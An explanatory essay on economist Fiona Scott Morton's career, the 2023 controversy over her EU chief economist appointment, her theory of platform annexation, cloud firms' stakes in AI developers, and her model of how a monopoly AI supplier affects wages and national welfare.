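# Fiona Scott Morton on competition, antitrust and market power in AI

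## Fiona Scott Morton's career and the ideas her work relies on

Fiona Scott Morton is an American economist at Yale University who works on competition and antitrust, the law against monopolies, cartels and harmful mergers. She holds that how much the public gains from artificial intelligence depends on whether its suppliers have to compete for customers. She also holds that regulators should protect that competition before one firm comes to dominate a market, because antitrust cases tend to end too late to restore it.

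Scott Morton trained in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms set prices, compete and keep rivals out. She earned her doctorate at MIT in 1994 and has taught at the Yale School of Management since 1999. From May 2011 to December 2012 she was chief economist of the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, where she oversaw almost fifty economists working on mergers and monopoly cases. While she was there, the division blocked AT&T's purchase of its rival T-Mobile. In 2019 she chaired a committee of scholars on digital platforms. Its report for the University of Chicago's Stigler Center proposed a new regulator. That August she launched the Thurman Arnold Project, a Yale programme on competition policy, with money from the Knight Foundation and the Omidyar Network. She is also a senior fellow at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. Her Bruegel profile,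 *Fiona M. Scott Morton*, lists recent work on app stores, markets for personal data and AI assistants on phones.

### The European appointment of 2023

In 2023 she came close to becoming chief competition economist at the European Commission, the EU's executive. The chief economist oversees the economic evidence in antitrust, merger and state-aid cases. The post normally goes to an EU citizen, but in March the commissioners opened it to all nationalities, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager addresses MEPs’ concerns about integrity and nationality*. The press soon named Scott Morton as the likely choice, and six civil-society organisations wrote to object. Renouveau & Démocratie's *The procedure for appointing DG COMP's Chief Economist* (2023), a hostile chronology from a union of EU staff, dates their letter to 2 May. Balanced Economy Project's *On the European Commission's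 next Chief Competition Economist* (2023) summarises their three complaints: her recent work for Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Pfizer and others; oddities in the hiring process; and what they considered an outdated approach to concentrated economic power.

The Commission went ahead with Scott Morton's appointment on 11 July 2023, with a start date of 1 September, according to its notice *Appointment of new Chief Competition Economist* (2023). On 13 July several French ministers asked the Commission to reconsider. The leaders of four groups in the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens, did the same the next day in a letter reproduced in Renew Europe's *The European Commission must defend EU’s interests and reverse the decision* (2023). They could not see why the EU would consider a non-European for such a strategic post at a time of worry about foreign interference. They also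 cited her ties to American technology companies and her supposed hostility to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law that places standing duties on the largest platforms. A Commission spokeswoman said the same day that the decision stood, according to Agence Europe's *Despite criticism, European Commission is maintaining appointment of American Fiona Scott Morton*.

Almost 40 economists, including the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström, wrote in support of the appointment, Crofts and Newman (2023) reported on 17 July in *Economists rally behind Scott Morton as EU’s next chief competition economist*. But five commissioners reportedly wanted a reassessment, according to Renouveau & Démocratie, and on 18 July President Emmanuel Macron of France publicly asked whether no European researcher could do the job. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, defended the choice before a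 parliamentary committee that day. Scott Morton withdrew on 19 July without having taken up the post. Her letter, quoted by Euronews (2023), cited the controversy over "the selection of a non-European" and the need for the department to have the EU's full backing.

Macron's best argument was practical. For the first two years of her three-year contract, Commission rules would have kept her off cases involving companies she had worked for, and he doubted that it made sense to hire an adviser on those terms. Tommaso Valletti, who had once held the job, said that with such recusals the Commission loses "its thinking head". Bruegel's *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton* quotes him but takes her side. It also names seven companies that the DMA would probably cover (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung), three of which had been her clients.

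Vestager replied that the rule would seldom matter, because she expected a handful of recusals at most, with a member of the chief economist's team standing in each time. Earlier chief economists had also stepped aside from cases, and the post carried no power to open or decide one. The rule may also have been narrower than Macron implied. According to Bruegel, it covered only companies Scott Morton had worked for in the 12 months before starting. Someone close to her told the Financial Times that her consulting for large technology companies had ended two years earlier, though Balanced Economy Project pointed to work for Microsoft dated December 2022. The Commission would therefore have lost her advice on some cases, but perhaps only those involving Microsoft.

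The two sides mostly addressed different questions about nationality. Macron wanted Europe to train and use its own experts, and remarked that neither Washington nor Beijing would give a European such a role. Vestager had a vacancy to fill, and of the 11 people who had applied, four were eligible and the Commission thought Scott Morton the best of them. Unlike the dispute over nationality, the complaint about her view of the DMA is relevant to whether she is right about AI, but it is less convincing now. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argues for using the DMA to open phones to rival AI assistants.

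### Her consulting and the conflict-of-interest objection

Scott Morton is an academic affiliate of Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy that supplies economists to companies in competition disputes. CRA's profile of her, *Fiona Scott Morton*, lists three engagements. Two were for Microsoft, on its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard and on an EU investigation of its Teams software. The third was for the drug maker Regeneron, which won a $406 million verdict against its competitor Amgen for bundling drug sales. In Bloomberg's *Star critic of Big Tech has side gig working for Amazon, Apple* (2020), Scott Morton said that her work for Apple went back several years and that she had begun advising Amazon within the past year.

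The dispute in 2020 was about papers Scott Morton had co-written on how the US could bring antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. The papers did not disclose that Apple and Amazon were her clients. She answered that neither company had paid for the papers or was their focus, and that she works only for companies she is comfortable "are not breaking the law". Gene Kimmelman, whose advocacy group Public Knowledge collaborated on the papers, said that she had told him about both clients. George DeMartino, who studies ethics in economics at the University of Denver, thought she should have told readers as well, though he did not question her integrity. DeMartino seems right, because under the American Economic Association's principles, authors should disclose potential conflicts as well as actual ones, and telling Kimmelman did not inform the papers' readers.

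This is a good reason to look hard at what she chose to write about. The papers argued for action against Google and Facebook but did not discuss possible harm from Apple and Amazon, which also faced federal investigations at the time. The Google paper named Amazon as an alternative place for advertisers to buy space, and a reader who knew of the contract might have checked that claim more carefully. The remedies she favors deserve the same attention. In *After the Scott Morton storm, the fight is on* (2023), an opinion piece for the European Policy Centre, Georg Riekeles complains that she argued against breaking up technology companies without disclosing that they were paying her, and says that some members of her team at Yale resigned in protest. In her AI work, she also calls for access to platforms rather than break-ups, which is the milder outcome for the platforms' owners.

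But Scott Morton's client list does not make her arguments wrong. The papers on Google and Facebook relied on public information that anyone can check. Her AI work also affects companies' interests in different ways. She writes that the partnership between Apple and Google over Google's AI model Gemini may need investigation, depending on how Apple complies with the DMA, which is not a position that helps Apple. Opening Google's Android phones to other assistants could help Microsoft, which offers one. There is no evidence that either company was involved in the paper, and the case for access has to be judged on its economics.

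### The concepts behind the argument

That economics begins with market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. For example, a café beyond airport security can charge double for a sandwich because hardly anyone will go back out through the queue for a cheaper one. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, ask what happens to wages and prices when the seller of AI has market power and whole industries are its customers.

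A firm can defend market power through foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs, customers or distribution they need to compete. Microsoft's tying of Teams, its program for meetings and chat, to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook is a possible example, because a company that already has one meeting program in the package has little reason to pay for another, however good. The European Commission raised preliminary concerns and then accepted commitments from Microsoft on 12 September 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, so the case closed without a finding that Microsoft had broken the law. Scott Morton was on Microsoft's side in the case, according to CRA's *European Commission concludes Microsoft Teams investigation*.

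Foreclosure is easier when customers single-home, meaning they use just one platform for a given purpose. A restaurant that takes orders through three delivery apps is multi-homing, and a fourth app can sign it up without persuading it to drop the others. Most people carry only one phone, however, so the maker of a new AI assistant must reach them through the operating system they already have. This is why Bruegel's *How is the Digital Markets Act supporting AI innovation in Europe?* (2026) concludes that whoever controls that system controls which AI services can compete.

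Some markets also tip, meaning that past a certain point the leader's advantage reinforces itself until one firm dominates. For example, people join the messaging app their friends use, and each new user makes it more useful to others, until a better app with no users cannot attract any. In AI, markets may tip because of costs instead. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find large economies of scale in foundation models, the big general-purpose models behind most AI products. Computing power, data and skilled staff are expensive, and a firm with more customers can spread those costs more widely.

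American spending data from 2026 are more reassuring. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card transactions from 174 million consumers to study who pays for AI services. About 2.9% of US consumers did so in April 2026. Annual retention at the major providers was only 20% to 45%, and switching rose around the release of major new models. The estimates suggest that buyers care a great deal about price and much less about which company they buy from. A market about to tip would probably look different. Still, multi-homing has declined as each service has come to do more. Scott Morton's recent work is about businesses that build AI into their products and people who use the assistant that came with their phone, and card data on paying consumers cannot reveal much about either group.

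Her preferred remedy for phones is interoperability, the ability of rival products to work with a platform's functions. For example, if wireless headphones can pair with another company's phone, the phone's owner can shop around for headphones without changing phones. The same principle applies to AI assistants, although they need much more from the phone than headphones do.

Governments can promote competition through antitrust or ex ante regulation. In an antitrust case, an authority or an injured rival must prove that particular conduct did harm before a court or agency orders a change. Ex ante regulation sets rules that bind firms in advance, much as a speed limit binds all drivers, while an antitrust case is more like a claim for careless driving after a crash. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is ex ante regulation. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes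 it as a list of "dos" and "don'ts" for gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission designates under the Act.

Critics of early rules for AI worry that they would also hold back firms that would have done no harm. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, warns that regulating before it is clear how these markets will develop could discourage innovation. Scott Morton fears that by then one firm may already dominate. The disagreement is about how likely AI markets are to end up dominated by one firm, and how hard it is to restore competition once that happens.

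### The layers of AI supply

Those questions may have different answers in different parts of the industry, because AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers. Nvidia and a few others design the chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google fill data centres with them and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to train foundation models on broad data, and other firms adapt the models into applications such as language tutors or customer-service systems. The last layer is distribution, where an application reaches customers through a phone operating system, office software or an online platform. Athey and Scott Morton see concentration at several layers, with Nvidia's position in advanced chips as their first example. They also see a risk of foreclosure where a company that controls distribution also supplies AI. Google does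 both, since it makes Gemini and the Android system on which rival assistants have to run.

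## Her account of platform power and what it implies for AI partnerships

Scott Morton developed her account of platform power by studying search, social networks and online advertising, mostly before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. She found that companies in those markets used a strong position in one business to weaken competition in another. Cloud companies now own stakes in the developers of leading AI models, which raises the question of whether they could do the same.

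### The Stigler Committee

In 2019 Scott Morton chaired the market structure and antitrust subcommittee, one of four in the Stigler Committee on Digital Platforms, a group of more than 30 academics and policymakers. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Filippo Lancieri, then a research fellow there, summarised all four subcommittees' studies in the policy brief that opens the committee's *Final Report* (2019). They chose which proposals to include and warned that the subcommittee chairs might not agree with their selection, so the brief's recommendations are not necessarily hers.

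Zingales and Lancieri give several reasons why digital markets tip. These include network effects (the pull of a service that many people already use), economies of scale, the almost zero cost of serving one more customer, and the way more data improves the product. Cheap online distribution also lets the leader reach the whole world. None of these features is new, but digital markets combine them all. A newcomer would have to match the leader's scale and data before it had the customers to pay for either.

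Consumer habits help the leader too, because people tend to keep the default option. Google paid Apple an estimated $12 billion a year to be the default search engine on the iPhone. Microsoft rewards people for searching with Bing but still could not take market share from Google. Zingales and Lancieri treat this as a sign of high barriers to entry, but it could also mean that people preferred Google's results, so the example is weaker than they suggest.

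When consumers mostly use one provider, or "single-home", that provider gains what the brief calls "bottleneck power", the power to direct its users' attention. Most websites, for example, depend on Google for visitors and have to accept its terms. A platform can have this power over its own users even if rivals serve other people. If a company keeps all its computing with one cloud provider, that provider is in a similar position towards anyone who wants to sell the company AI.

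The brief's proposals would make it easier to act before a market tips:

- **Mergers:** Authorities would review purchases by platforms according to the price paid, because a start-up with little revenue can escape the usual thresholds. A dominant platform would have to prove that its purchase would not harm competition.
- **Conduct:** Exclusive contracts and loyalty discounts would get closer scrutiny. If Uber barred its drivers from working for Lyft, for instance, Lyft would find it much harder to compete.
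- **Interoperability:** Social networks would have to connect with one another, as phone companies do.
- **A digital regulator:** A single authority would set open standards, oversee access to data and assist with merger reviews. Zingales and Lancieri would start it inside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency, partly to reduce the risk that industry captures it.

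Not everyone accepts that these markets tip so readily. Ezrielev and Marquez (2021), in *Interoperability*, argue that tipping is unlikely where multi-homing is easy and platforms cater to different tastes. Barnett (2026), a law professor at the University of Southern California, points in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* to leaders that fell quickly, such as Nokia and BlackBerry in mobile phones. Barnett is right that leading platforms can lose their position, but the companies that displaced Nokia and BlackBerry have kept theirs for a long time. Stucke and Ezrachi observe in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that Apple and Google still supply the leading phone operating systems. The argument about multi-homing is stronger, but it assumes that multi-homing will stay easy, and a leading platform has good reason to make it harder.

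### How a platform annexes a tool

*Platform Annexation* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2021) describes how a platform can take control of a tool that its users rely on to deal with several platforms, and then run the tool so that dealing with the others becomes harder.

A leading platform would like to avoid the kind of competition found in ride-hailing. Many riders have accounts with both Uber and Lyft, and many drivers keep both apps open, so the two companies have to compete over the take rate, the gap between what the rider pays and what the driver receives. If a rider pays $20 and the driver gets $15, the platform keeps $5. If it tried to keep $8, it would lose riders, drivers or both.

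A good tool makes multi-homing even easier. For example, a shop might use one program to list its goods on every online marketplace. The shop can then add a new marketplace with little effort, so the new marketplace has something to sell to its first visitors. In *Platform Annexation*, a one-slide summary of the idea, Scott Morton (2026) adds that such tools have bargaining power because they bring many customers together.

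Suppose the largest marketplace buys the program. It can let the program's connection to rival marketplaces deteriorate, or delay improvements to it. It can also refuse competing programs full access to its own marketplace. Sellers then list fewer goods on the rivals, and some shoppers leave because they find less there. By then a better program would not help sellers much, because it would have few good alternatives to connect them to.

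Sellers could prevent this by switching programs early, but each has little reason to. Most of their sales already came from the largest marketplace, so at first they lose little and may not notice. Switching also costs money, and the new owner can give its program away or reward sellers for using it. Every seller benefits if the smaller marketplaces survive, since that holds fees down, but each would rather leave the switching to others. Eventually sellers receive less, buyers pay more, and the surviving platform has less reason to improve.

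Chicago school economists doubted that a monopolist could gain much by extending its power in this way. If it already charges as much as customers will pay for its main product, it can charge more for an add-on only by charging less for the main product. Buying a supplier can even lower prices, because the supplier no longer adds its own mark-up. Athey and Scott Morton answer that this argument takes the monopoly as given. In the case they analyze, the platform's market power depends on how many of its users also use rival platforms, and control of the tool changes that number.

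They therefore want authorities to examine these purchases as strictly as mergers between competitors. That makes sense when a leading platform buys a popular tool, and their proposal is roughly limited to such cases. A small platform usually wants its tools to work with everyone else's. Even a large one can help its customers by making a missing product, as Amazon did with the Kindle.

Their main example is Google's purchase of DoubleClick, announced in 2007. Publishers such as the New York Times used DoubleClick's software to sell advertising space on their websites. The software let them compare offers from several ad exchanges, the marketplaces where advertisers bid for space. DoubleClick had an estimated 60% or more of the market for this software. While independent, DoubleClick did best by finding publishers the highest price, wherever that came from. After the purchase, Google also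 owned an exchange and earned more when sales went through it.

According to Athey and Scott Morton, Google then changed the software to favour its own exchange, which could see competing bids before placing its own. Google also kept its search advertisers, many of them small companies, off other exchanges, so a publisher that switched software risked losing access to them. Switching was also costly, and Google disclosed so little about its fees that publishers could not easily work out what they would gain.

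The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, warned of several of these problems when Google bought DoubleClick, so the theory doesn't rest only on hindsight. The case shows how annexation can work, but Athey and Scott Morton do not estimate how much publishers lost or how the market would have developed if DoubleClick had stayed independent.

Their preferred remedy is mandatory interoperability, which would require the platform to give outside toolmakers the same connection that its own tool uses. They expect this to be fairly simple where the products worked well together before the platform interfered. An authority could also make the platform sell off the tool.

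### Keeping the connection fair

A platform under such an order could comply on paper while making the connection slow or unreliable. Vine, a video app, let its users find their Facebook friends through a connection that Facebook provided. Facebook disabled the feature after its competitor Twitter bought Vine. In *Equitable Interoperability*, Crawford, Crémer, Scott Morton and five colleagues (2023) use the episode to argue that a dominant company should not control the connection by itself.

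They propose letting rivals connect to the platform on terms as good as those it gives its own services. The regulator would first identify services with entrenched market power and strong network effects, whose users rarely use competing services as well. It could then ask a committee of rivals, possible entrants and neutral experts to design the connection with the platform. Outside companies would need a licence, to keep out those with poor security or privacy. Britain's Open Banking rules similarly let licensed financial apps access a customer's bank data through a standard connection if the customer agrees.

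Most of the protection against evasion comes from the regulator's power to block changes. If the platform wanted to alter the connection just as a competitor was gaining customers, the regulator could delay the change, investigate it and reject it. Crawford and colleagues also suggest fines and rewards for whistleblowers. To keep the regulator from holding up useful improvements, they would let the committee's proposals take effect after a set number of days unless the regulator objected.

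If a platform kept breaking the rules, the regulator could force it to sell part of its business. Scott Morton supports break-ups here as a last resort, so Riekeles's complaint that she argued against them is incomplete.

Not all of the authors expect the remedy to work on every platform they discuss, and they leave open whether the platform should be able to charge for access. They also note that the European Commission spent a decade applying remedies to Google's search business while Google's market power grew. Kades and Scott Morton (2020) had already said in *Interoperability as a competition remedy for digital networks* that interoperability is probably necessary for social networks but may not be sufficient. The proposal needs a regulator with enough technical skill to recognise a harmful change and enough political support to order a sale.

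### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

Microsoft has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic in March 2024 and announced another $4 billion that November. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also invested in Anthropic. In January 2024 the FTC ordered the companies to provide information about these partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and could make it costlier for developers to switch cloud providers. They also found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services.

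*Platform Annexation* does not discuss these deals, and Crawford and colleagues say they do not address competition in cloud services. Scott Morton does not say in either paper what the theory implies for AI partnerships, so any such implications are inferences from her work.

The theory applies only if the investor controls something that helps customers use several clouds or switch between them, which could be an AI model. Suppose a business has built its customer-service system on Claude, Anthropic's model. If every cloud sells Claude, the business can change clouds and keep its model. If Amazon could keep Claude off other clouds, or delay new versions there by months, the business would have a reason to stay with Amazon even if a competitor offered better service.

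DoubleClick is an imperfect comparison because customers want a model for its own sake, not just as a way to reach a cloud. Amazon's Bedrock, which cloud customers use to get AI models, is closer. Amazon has an interest in which models they pick because it makes some itself and has invested in Anthropic, which makes Claude. It could steer customers through prices or by making some models work better with the rest of its cloud. The investment alone doesn't show that Amazon does this; one would have to look at how it runs Bedrock.

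Stucke and Ezrachi worry more broadly that the largest technology companies will extend their power across every layer of AI. Ezrachi served on Scott Morton's Stigler subcommittee. Like her, they think it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it later. But in their picture of a competitive market, no company would operate in more than one layer. This demanding standard would count against a cloud company that developed a good model without restricting anyone.

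Barnett thinks the partnerships mostly help competition. Cloud companies have money and computing power, developers have expertise, and each supplies what the other lacks. A leading model costs so much to build that ordinary venture investors might not have funded OpenAI's entry. He therefore thinks critics should explain how independent developers could have entered the market as quickly without the partnerships. He warns that if regulators discourage the deals, only the largest platforms may be able to afford to build these models.

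He is criticizing regulators, and he shares more of Scott Morton's economics than his tone suggests. He accepts that foreclosure of equally efficient rivals can harm competition, and he considers the US government's case over Microsoft's treatment of Netscape, an early web browser, a coherent example. He doubts that anything similar is happening in AI, because the contracts are mostly non-exclusive.

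The history of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft partly supports Barnett. OpenAI first agreed to use only Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In January 2025 that became a duty to offer Microsoft the business first, and that duty ended in October 2025. OpenAI has also bought computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and has licensed its chatbot to Apple. Barnett adds that Microsoft has no voting rights in OpenAI and gave up its board observer seat in July 2024.

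This shows that OpenAI can buy computing power from Microsoft's competitors, but annexation depends more on where OpenAI can sell. Its purchases from Google do not show whether Google's cloud customers can get OpenAI's models through Google, and Apple does not compete with Azure for cloud customers.

Microsoft loosened its terms with OpenAI only after regulators had begun to investigate. Barnett takes the looser terms as a sign that any plan to keep OpenAI to itself had failed. But the investigations may have influenced Microsoft, or OpenAI may have needed more computing power than Microsoft could supply.

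Barnett's point about money is more convincing, but it justifies the investments better than it does every condition attached to them. A cloud company can fund a developer without deciding where the developer sells its models. Still, a developer may have to accept some restrictions to get the money, since an investor might pay less for a stake that brought its cloud no extra business. The contracts would show which explanation fits better.

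| Contract term | Would suggest annexation | Would suggest an ordinary investment |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer may sell | Only on the investor's cloud, or later and in worse versions elsewhere | On any cloud, with the same versions at the same time |
| Required spending | Most of the developer's computing budget for years | A share that leaves room for other clouds |
| Confidential information | The investor's own AI and sales teams can see it | Only staff who manage the investment can see it |
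| Control | A veto over other investors or partners | No say over them |

The first two terms matter most. A contract can avoid the word "exclusive" and still have much the same effect if the developer has to spend nearly all its computing budget with one company. Anthropic's agreement made Amazon its "primary" cloud provider, which allows for others but leaves unclear how much business they can win. But Anthropic has also taken money from Alphabet, and with two competing investors, each should find it harder to keep Anthropic's models from the other.

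If the terms turn out to be restrictive, Scott Morton's remedies suggest removing the restriction and leaving the investment in place. A regulator could require a model sold on the investor's cloud to be available to other clouds on equal terms. That would address much of Barnett's concern about funding, though investors might offer less without the restriction.

Stricter merger rules alone might not catch such terms, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and senior staff of the developer Inflection AI and licensed its technology, at an estimated cost of more than $1 billion. British, German and EU authorities looked into the deal but did not take it further.

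## What costly AI would do to wages and welfare

In their 2025 paper on AI prices and wages, Athey and Scott Morton argue that AI is unlikely to make goods cheap and abundant without competition, because a seller with market power can keep most of the savings for itself. Growth economists often assume that AI will bring this cheap abundance.

### A country that buys its AI abroad

Their main model has two sectors, A and B, which sell only to domestic customers. Sector A might be restaurants and care homes, and sector B insurance and other office services. Both employ skilled and unskilled workers. Each firm in sector B sells its own version of the product, and new firms keep entering until the typical firm only just covers its fixed costs.

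A foreign monopolist then offers AI to the firms in sector B. It can charge a usage fee, which rises with a firm's output, and an access fee, which a firm pays to have the AI at all. Firms either adopt the AI completely or keep the old way of working. Adopters still need skilled staff but no unskilled ones. The displaced workers all find jobs in sector A, where wages fall because each extra worker adds less output than the one before.

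When an insurer replaces its claims clerks with AI from a foreign company, money that the clerks used to spend in local shops leaves the country as fees. The insurer has no reason to consider this loss, or the effect on wages elsewhere, when it decides whether to adopt AI. The country can therefore end up poorer even if every firm makes a sensible choice.

### How displaced workers can lose twice

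Workers who lose their jobs to a cheap import usually benefit if it becomes more expensive. For example, a tariff on foreign shoes can save jobs in domestic shoe factories. One might expect costly AI to protect workers in the same way.

Athey and Scott Morton find that a higher AI usage fee can hurt displaced workers a second time, which they call "double harm". Cheap AI first pushes unskilled workers into sector A and cuts their real wages. If the supplier then raises its usage fee a little, firms in sector B still find AI cheaper than the old method, so they rehire nobody. But they do raise their prices, and some of them close, so the displaced workers pay more and have less choice.

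The second loss is not certain. Costlier AI shrinks sector B, so some skilled workers move to sector A, where they may make unskilled workers more productive. The displaced workers' pay can then rise, but they gain only if it rises faster than prices. It does not if skilled and unskilled workers can easily do each other's jobs in sector A. In the extreme case, where the two groups are interchangeable and households spend half their income on sector B, a fee increase equal to 2% of that sector's unit cost lowers everyone's real wage by about 1%. But if sector A needs the two groups in fixed proportions, such as one nurse for every two care assistants, the displaced workers' real wages may rise.

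### How much the country gains or loses

Athey and Scott Morton compare the country's real income with and without AI:

WAI/W0 = (m0/mAI)^α × (F/(F+φ))^(α/(σ−1)) × (YAI/Y0)^(1+α/(σ−1))

- **WAI/W0** is real income with AI divided by real income without it, so the country gains if the ratio is above 1.
- **m0 and mAI** are the costs of producing one more unit in sector B without and with AI. The usage fee is part of mAI.
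- **α** is the share of their income that households spend on sector B.
- **F** is a fixed cost that each firm in sector B pays at home, such as a licence, and **φ** is the access fee it pays to the AI supplier.
- **σ** measures how readily customers switch between the firms in sector B. It is always above 1.
- **YAI and Y0** are national income with and without AI, measured against sector A's prices.

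A lower unit cost makes sector B's products cheaper. An access fee reduces the number of firms that can cover their costs, so customers have less choice. Income has an exponent above 1 because a poorer country can buy less and supports fewer firms.

The income ratios in this example are assumed, not solved from the model. Let α = 0.5, σ = 3 and m0 = 1. If cheap AI halves the unit cost to 0.5, with no access fee and no change in national income, the ratio is 1.41, which means the country is 41% better off.

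If the supplier charges the most that firms will pay, the access fee is half of F, the unit cost is 0.735 and national income is 10% lower. The ratio drops to 0.92, so the country is 8% worse off than if AI had never arrived, even though sector B still produces more cheaply than before. It also has 40% fewer firms.

With the same numbers, a worker can lose both pay and most of the benefit of lower prices. Suppose displacement cuts a clerk's pay by 35%. With cheap AI, lower prices make up for most of that, and the clerk's real pay falls by 8%. If the supplier then raises its fees as above and the clerk's pay stays at the reduced level, real pay is 33% below its starting point.

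### The limit on what the supplier can charge

Even a monopolist cannot charge whatever it likes, because firms can go back to working without AI. The adoption frontier is the set of highest usage and access fees at which firms still adopt AI.

If one insurer gave up AI while its rivals kept using it, that insurer would stop paying the access fee and could hire clerks at the lower wages that prevailed after its rivals dismissed theirs. But if its unit cost were still higher than theirs, it would have to charge more and would sell less.

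New firms enter until a firm with AI earns just enough to cover F + φ. The insurer without AI earns that amount multiplied by (mAI/mdev)^(σ−1), where mdev is its own unit cost. It has no reason to give up AI if this would not cover F, the only fixed cost it still has. That gives the limit:

mAI ≤ mdev × (F/(F+φ))^(1/(σ−1))

In the illustration, lower wages reduce the cost of the old method from 1 to 0.9. With an access fee of half of F, the limit is 0.9 × √(2/3), or 0.735. A higher access fee would lower the usage fee that firms accept.

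The supplier usually does best at this limit, but not always, because high fees also reduce national income and therefore its customers' sales. It typically charges both a usage fee and an access fee. In textbook pricing, a monopolist keeps the usage fee low and takes its profit through the access fee, which does not discourage use. Here the access fee drives some firms out of business, so a supplier that relied on it alone would lose customers.

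This is why capping one fee may achieve little. If the government bans the access fee, firms can afford a higher usage fee, and the supplier can raise it until the firms' unit cost reaches 0.9. If the government caps the usage fee instead, the supplier can raise the access fee. The table continues the illustration, with wages and national income held at the same levels in all three costly cases.

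| | Access fee | Unit cost with AI | Real income relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI | 0 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Both fees, at the limit | 0.5F | 0.735 | 0.92 |
| Access fee banned | 0 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Usage fee capped | 2.24F | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The last three results are the same because substituting the limit into the welfare ratio cancels the access fee. This leaves only national income and (m0/mdev)^α, the fall in the cost of working without AI. That cost fell only because wages did. At the limit, households therefore get lower prices only to the extent that workers get lower pay, and the supplier takes the benefit of the technology itself.

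### Two conditions for broad gains

Athey and Scott Morton conclude that most people gain only if AI prices fall along with the real cost savings and displaced workers find productive work. The price cuts would have to come from either competition or regulation of both fees. Governments could help displaced workers with training, or by paying for more teaching, nursing and care. AI tools might make people better at these jobs.

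If a government pursued only the second aim, part of what it spent on training could end up with the AI supplier. If training raises wages in sector A, clerks become more expensive to hire, so working without AI becomes less attractive and the monopolist can charge more. In the illustration, if the cost of the old method rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the highest unit cost that firms will accept with AI rises from 0.735 to 0.776.

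### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on foreign ownership. If enough of the fees stayed at home to keep national income unchanged, the costly case in the illustration would give 1.05, a small gain instead of a loss. The model therefore suits a country that imports its AI better than the United States. Athey and Scott Morton reply that it is also a useful approximation where domestic profits do not circulate widely. That is reasonable for displaced workers, since a clerk gains little from the profits of an AI company in the same country unless the government taxes and redistributes them. The approximation is less convincing for national income, which includes those profits no matter who in the country receives them.

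The model may be too optimistic for some countries because it leaves out exports. A country that sells call-centre services abroad could lose that business as its foreign customers adopt AI.

The assumption that AI replaces every unskilled worker in sector B is harder to defend, since many firms will automate some tasks and keep people for others. If a higher price leads them to keep more people, costly AI protects some jobs, as a tariff would. Using US data, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) similarly find that an AI company concerned with labor market stability should charge more than the profit-maximizing price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers.

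But they also find that a company that values welfare as well as profit should price closer to the cost of supply, because the efficiency gains outweigh the distributional concerns. Their results therefore support Athey and Scott Morton on the value of cheap AI but cast doubt on double harm. The disagreement is about how many jobs a price rise would save, which will vary by industry. If fees rose slightly, a firm still deciding how many clerks to replace might keep a few more, but one that has already closed its claims department is unlikely to reopen it.

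In the model, technology is also fixed, so lower profits cannot delay better AI. Athey and Scott Morton concede that if monopoly profits are the main reward for investing in frontier models, restricting them too aggressively could weaken the incentive to innovate. They add that high access fees can slow innovation among the firms that use AI, but they do not estimate either effect. The weaker incentive is a stronger objection to price caps than to competition, because although competition also reduces profits, a company with close rivals has to keep improving its AI to keep its customers.

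### Tucker's comment

Catherine Tucker, who teaches pricing at MIT, was the paper's discussant and wrote the *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025) published with it. Describing her conference piece in a podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she said economists fear a "double whammy" in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist takes the gains from AI. In her view, whether this happens depends on how companies end up making money from AI.

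Her example is the early web. In the late 1990s, people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney for a prominent place in a browser menu. The menu soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the web instead. The same could happen with chatbots. R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* cites reports that OpenAI was considering versions of ChatGPT with advertising.

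Tucker is right that a model built on fees may not fit people who use a chatbot at home, but Athey and Scott Morton are writing about sales to businesses. An insurer that processes claims with AI will probably pay for it directly, and Tucker noted that many AI companies charge by the query, which is a usage fee. For business customers, she thinks the result depends on how competitive the AI suppliers and the firms that buy from them are, which is close to Athey and Scott Morton's position.

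Tucker's remarks about entry are more damaging. She said that predictions from even two years earlier about how hard it would be to enter the market had proved completely wrong, and she saw little evidence of large network effects or economies of scale. She has connections on both sides of the argument. Her *Disclosure Statement* (2022) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the companies she has advised, and Athey among her doctoral advisers.

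### A monopoly model in a market with rivals

The AI market of late 2026 differs from the one in the economic model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell frontier models of similar ability, and businesses can also choose cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If one supplier raises its fees, customers can switch to another instead of going back to working without AI. That should keep prices much closer to the cheap case than to the adoption frontier.

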